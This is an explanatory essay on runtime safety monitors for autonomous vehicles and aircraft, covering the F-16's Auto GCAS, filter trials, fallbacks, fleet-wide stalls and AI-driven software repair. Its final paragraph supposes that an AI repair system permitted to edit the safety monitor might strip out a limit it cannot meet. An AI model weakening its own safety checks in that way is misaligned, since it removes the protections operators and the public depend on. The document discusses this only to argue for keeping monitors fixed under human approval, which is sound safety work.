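The designers could assume ice all the time, but a car that brakes for anything within 83 metres is useless in a city. They could have the car estimate the friction from the temperature or from slipping wheels, but the safety argument would then depend on that estimate, and the wheels may not slip until the car brakes. They could also have the car slow down when the road might be icy. At about 8 metres a second, it could stop within 26 metres even on ice, but somebody must decide what counts as "might be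 icy". Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, recommend stating explicitly what an assurance argument does not guarantee and how sensitive it is to changes in context, which here include ice.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best evidence from regular use comes from fighter aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

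Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When that path, with a safety margin, meets the ground, the system takes control. It gives control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. On the F-16, its only manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. Engineers can check this manoeuvre thoroughly in advance and pilots recognise it from their training, though it is not always the best escape.

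The designers' priorities, in order, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. Pilots who often fly low on purpose would not tolerate a system that repeatedly took control, and one said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. In 1995, researchers studied what counts as unnecessary by having pilots dive at the ground and recover when they became uncomfortable. The resulting rule was that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have acted. At 400 knots an aircraft travels about 300 metres in that time, so errors in the map or the predicted path must be small.

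Before the system entered service, a test team flew 141 hours and triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force began installing it in September 2014. Two F-16 pilots died in separate crashes into the ground or sea in the last two months of that year, but the system saved two others within four months of its introduction.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the US Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, counts 12 saves and 13 pilots, perhaps because it is more recent. AFRL says the system can prevent 98 percent of ground collisions. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to these collisions, so the system could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 pilot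 deaths.

These figures come from organisations that built the system, and calculating a failure rate would require the number of missed collisions and unnecessary recoveries as well as the number of saves. But the individual cases are persuasive, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little chance of recovering in time. Other users also seem convinced, as the system has been on the F-35 since 2019 and the US Navy is about to install it on two more types of jet, according to Aviation Week.

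Auto GCAS is also limited in scope. It relies on satellite positioning and the terrain map, and it does not act during landing or refuelling, if the aircraft is too slow, or if a subsystem it depends on has failed. Within those limits, it protects against unanticipated causes of a crash as well as familiar ones, because it responds to the approaching ground rather than the pilot's condition. But its designers had to anticipate the harm itself, and a system that monitors for hitting the ground does not protect against running out of fuel.

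### Trials with hostile pilots and learned controllers

A sudden switch to a fallback can be rough on passengers and machinery. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter that takes over gradually:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from its limits. It rises to 1 at the edge of the region from which the aircraft can still safely perform the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn.

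In September 2024 the researchers tested the filter on a modified F-16 in California. On five flights a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then dive below 18,700, but the aircraft stayed within those limits. The filter passed all 14 test points, although the acceleration exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. This is the same kind of problem as the friction problem, but here the consequences were minor. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

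A pilot trying to break the rules is a reasonable substitute for a faulty AI program, since the filter treats commands from either the same way. However, there were only 14 passes. Even if the tests were a random sample of such attacks, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that the filter fails against fewer than about one in five of them.

Tests of monitors on learned controllers in 2026 have been less reassuring. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone whose controller learned to fly from examples. In simulated missions, a monitor reduced one version's crash rate from 72.2 to 22.2 percent and raised its success rate to 52.2 percent. Most of the remaining missions presumably ran out of time. Even with this large improvement, the drone does not have the guaranteed recovery that Simplex requires. With the monitor, all six versions of the controller had similar success rates, between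 43 and 52 percent. The researchers therefore plan to replace the learned controller with a simple rule that flies straight to the next waypoint, to find out whether the learning contributes anything.

*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) reports better results from a different arrangement, in which a learned component makes limited corrections, a conventional controller counteracts its errors, and a filter limits how far and how fast the control surfaces can move. In trials where a model of an F-18 had to recover from dangerous attitudes, this combination gave the best overall balance of performance, though this has not yet been shown on a real aircraft.

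Monitors can also detect faults without taking control. Farrell and colleagues report that runtime monitors could detect faults that researchers deliberately introduced into a robot arm for capturing space debris. This is useful evidence, but it covers only faults the researchers thought to introduce.

### Responding to events that nobody listed

In 2011 drivers in Japan saw a tsunami coming, made U-turns and drove away. Few of them probably had a rule for tsunamis, but a general rule about getting away from danger was enough. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving machines similar general rules, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". On a motorway this might mean reducing speed, while a factory vehicle could stop at once.

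They also want machines to have responsibilities beyond the task. A taxi that cannot finish a journey should help its passenger find another way to travel, as a friend would. The machine should test its own components before it needs them, keep alternative plans ready, and notice when it has repeated an action without success. It should have some general knowledge, such as that boxes do not move by themselves but people do. If an unknown object blocks its path, it might nudge the object gently to check whether it is an empty cardboard box.

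Several of the principles concern other people and machines. A car in an empty lane beside a long queue should probably join the queue, because the other drivers may know that the lane is blocked. A machine should announce its intentions, ask for help, negotiate with others, and accept help it has not asked for. A passer-by should be able to warn it of danger. Such a warning might have saved Kit Kat, the cat in San Francisco, because a bystander saw him under the taxi but had no quick way to alert the vehicle.

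Marron and colleagues compiled the list from discussions with scientists and professionals and a workshop with students, and they report no experiments. Some of the principles can also fail. If one driverless car copies another that has misread a set of cones, both will drive into the roadworks. The rule about slowing down works only if the car detects its own uncertainty, and a car that confidently classifies a flood as a puddle will drive into it.

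An older approach, described in *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018), prepares for each harmful event separately. Engineers list the possible failures and attacks and design the system, often with backup parts, so that no single one is immediately fatal. When one occurs, the system detects it, isolates the affected part and recovers to a trustworthy state. For example, if one of three speed sensors gives a different reading from the other two, a computer can ignore it and use those two.

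This has worked well for small, centralised critical systems, but it requires a lot of spare capacity because engineers reserve enough for the worst case of every event. For example, if there are ten kinds of event and recovering from each needs 8 percent of a computer's time, engineers would reserve 80 percent. Sifakis proposes that autonomous systems should instead share their resources and decide during operation how to use them. In the example, 16 percent would be enough if no more than two events ever happened together, but that limit is another assumption about the world. Sifakis also admits that the system may take too long to make these decisions to recover in time.

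Designers may also want a system to adapt its own behaviour. In their 2017 position paper *Adaptation to the Unforeseen*, Vassev and Hinchey argue that exhaustive checking of a model cannot cover unforeseen behaviour, although random simulation can cover some of it. They recommend fixed limits that the system may not cross without human approval, which in effect puts a monitor around the adaptation.

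David Woods, who studies how organisations cope with emergencies, uses "graceful extensibility" to mean a system's ability to stretch when events exceed its limits (*The Theory of Graceful Extensibility*, 2018). Every team or machine has limited capacity and will eventually run out. A brittle system then collapses suddenly. A more resilient one detects that its capacity is running low and obtains more from its neighbours, as an emergency department borrows beds and staff from other wards.

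Some of these proposals are designs that engineers can test now, while others are closer to aims.

| Proposal | How engineers could test it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex monitor | Command unsafe actions and check that the limits hold | Design in regular use |
| Detection, isolation and recovery for each event | Cause each listed event | Design in regular use |
| Slow down when confused | Present unfamiliar objects and measure the speed | Testable once somebody defines "confused" |
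| Accept warnings from passers-by | Ask strangers to stop the machine | Testable design |
| Recovery that shares resources during operation | Cause several events at once | Mostly an aim |
| General responsibility, negotiation | No agreed measure | Aim |
| Graceful extensibility | Increase the load past the limit and measure how performance falls | Aim, with partial measures |

### When stopping is dangerous

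A Simplex monitor needs a fallback that leads to a state the machine can safely stay in. For a car or a hovering drone, that state may be a standstill. Hobbs and colleagues note that an ordinary aircraft can circle instead and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Circling is safe only while the fuel lasts, so it gives people time but doesn't solve the problem.

The safe place may also be some distance away. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines, where satellite positioning does not work and the drone may lose its signal. Its fallback is to retrace its path and land. This is sensible but much more complicated than stopping, because the drone has to avoid walls and equipment on the way back. A car that fails in the fast lane of a motorway may need to cross two lanes of traffic to reach the hard shoulder, using cameras that may have caused the failure. Fallbacks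 like these are too complicated to verify easily.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a partial solution in which the fallback can be any program, even a neural network, as long as it only proposes plans. A verified component checks each plan, and the machine always keeps the latest one that passed. For example, before entering a tunnel, a car would need an approved plan for reaching the next lay-by, which it would follow if it later failed to produce a better one. The method suits a spacecraft with few objects nearby but is less dependable on a busy road, where another driver can block the lay-by a second after the check.

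Limits can conflict too. An aircraft might have to climb to avoid the ground and, at the same time, turn to stay out of forbidden airspace. Engineers can give each danger a separate monitor and have the aircraft respond to the most critical danger first. This makes the parts easier to verify, but the aircraft may then cross the less critical boundary. A single integrated monitor can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it is more expensive and takes longer to develop.

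Keeping a vehicle safe may also harm other people. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing monitors mainly prevent collisions and keep a vehicle on the road, without checking whether it can still complete its mission. If the vehicle is an ambulance, failing to arrive may be the most serious harm.

### Many machines and few helpers

Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 spends 0.1 percent of its time stopped by its monitor. If the stops are independent, on average one car is stopped at any moment, and the chance that ten or more are is less than one in a million. But if the stops share a cause, such as a faulty update or a sandstorm, the whole fleet might run normally for 999 hours and then stop for one. The average is the same, but all 1,000 cars block the streets at once. Testing one car at a time would not distinguish between these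 cases.

Remote workers can get stationary cars moving again, but their number is limited. In an invented example, each car in a fleet of 1,000 asks for help once every five hours, and each request takes two minutes. The 200 requests an hour keep about seven people busy, so a team of ten can handle them easily. During an emergency, each car might need help after every six minutes of driving. Ten people can answer only 300 requests an hour, so the average car would wait more than three hours each time. This is roughly what happened to Waymo's stalled cars in the San Francisco blackout. Avoiding long waits in the example would take more than 250 workers, nearly all of them idle on a normal day.

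The operator can reduce the need for help by letting cars handle the most common requests themselves in an emergency, or by keeping more cars from entering the affected area. It can also train other staff to assist, an example of the borrowed capacity Woods describes. Marron and colleagues add that designers should decide in advance whom a machine will contact, what skills that person needs and what information to send. Sometimes the best helper is a passer-by, who can see the situation directly and help without the car having to wait in the queue. But people could easily abuse a car that follows any stranger's instructions, so the designers might let strangers stop it but not steer it.

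### Automatic repair by AI

AI could shorten the time between a failure and its repair. Perkins, Kim and colleagues tested an early version of this idea in *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (2009), with a program called ClearView. It learned which conditions normally held while an application ran, identified those that failed during an attack, and tried small changes that restored them. It then monitored the running application and discarded changes that did not work. When professional hackers attacked an application in ten ways, ClearView blocked every attack and successfully repaired the application against seven, in about five minutes on average.

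Language models have since extended automatic repair to many more programs. In August 2025 DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. The systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair, which is much faster than the usual cycle of reports, corrections and releases. Models have improved considerably since then.

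Even a five-minute repair is 3,000 times too slow for a controller that must act within a tenth of a second. Automatic repair can therefore help the next car that meets the same situation, but rarely the first. It is also easiest when there is a clear sign of success, such as a program that no longer crashes. It is harder when a car enters a closed lane, because the repairer must work out what the car should have done. Waymo's cars continued to enter closed lanes even after engineers had updated the software.

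A controller that adjusts itself continuously could respond in time, but its behaviour is harder to predict. From 2006 to 2008 NASA flew an aircraft with a neural network that adapted the controls during flight. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports that the system behaved unpredictably under unexpected flight conditions and faults, which is when adaptation would be most useful. In 2009 NASA began a new project to develop adaptive controls that engineers could verify more thoroughly.

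Simplex lets a company use fast repairs without fully trusting them. If the monitor and the simple controller stay the same, an AI system can change the complex controller within an hour, and the old proof still covers the limits that the monitor enforces. The company can try the change on recorded incidents and then on a few cars, so a bad repair does not reach the whole fleet at once. It should not let the AI system change the monitor, because the system might remove a limit that it cannot satisfy. A person would still have to approve any change to the monitor, such as correcting a wrong assumption about ice.
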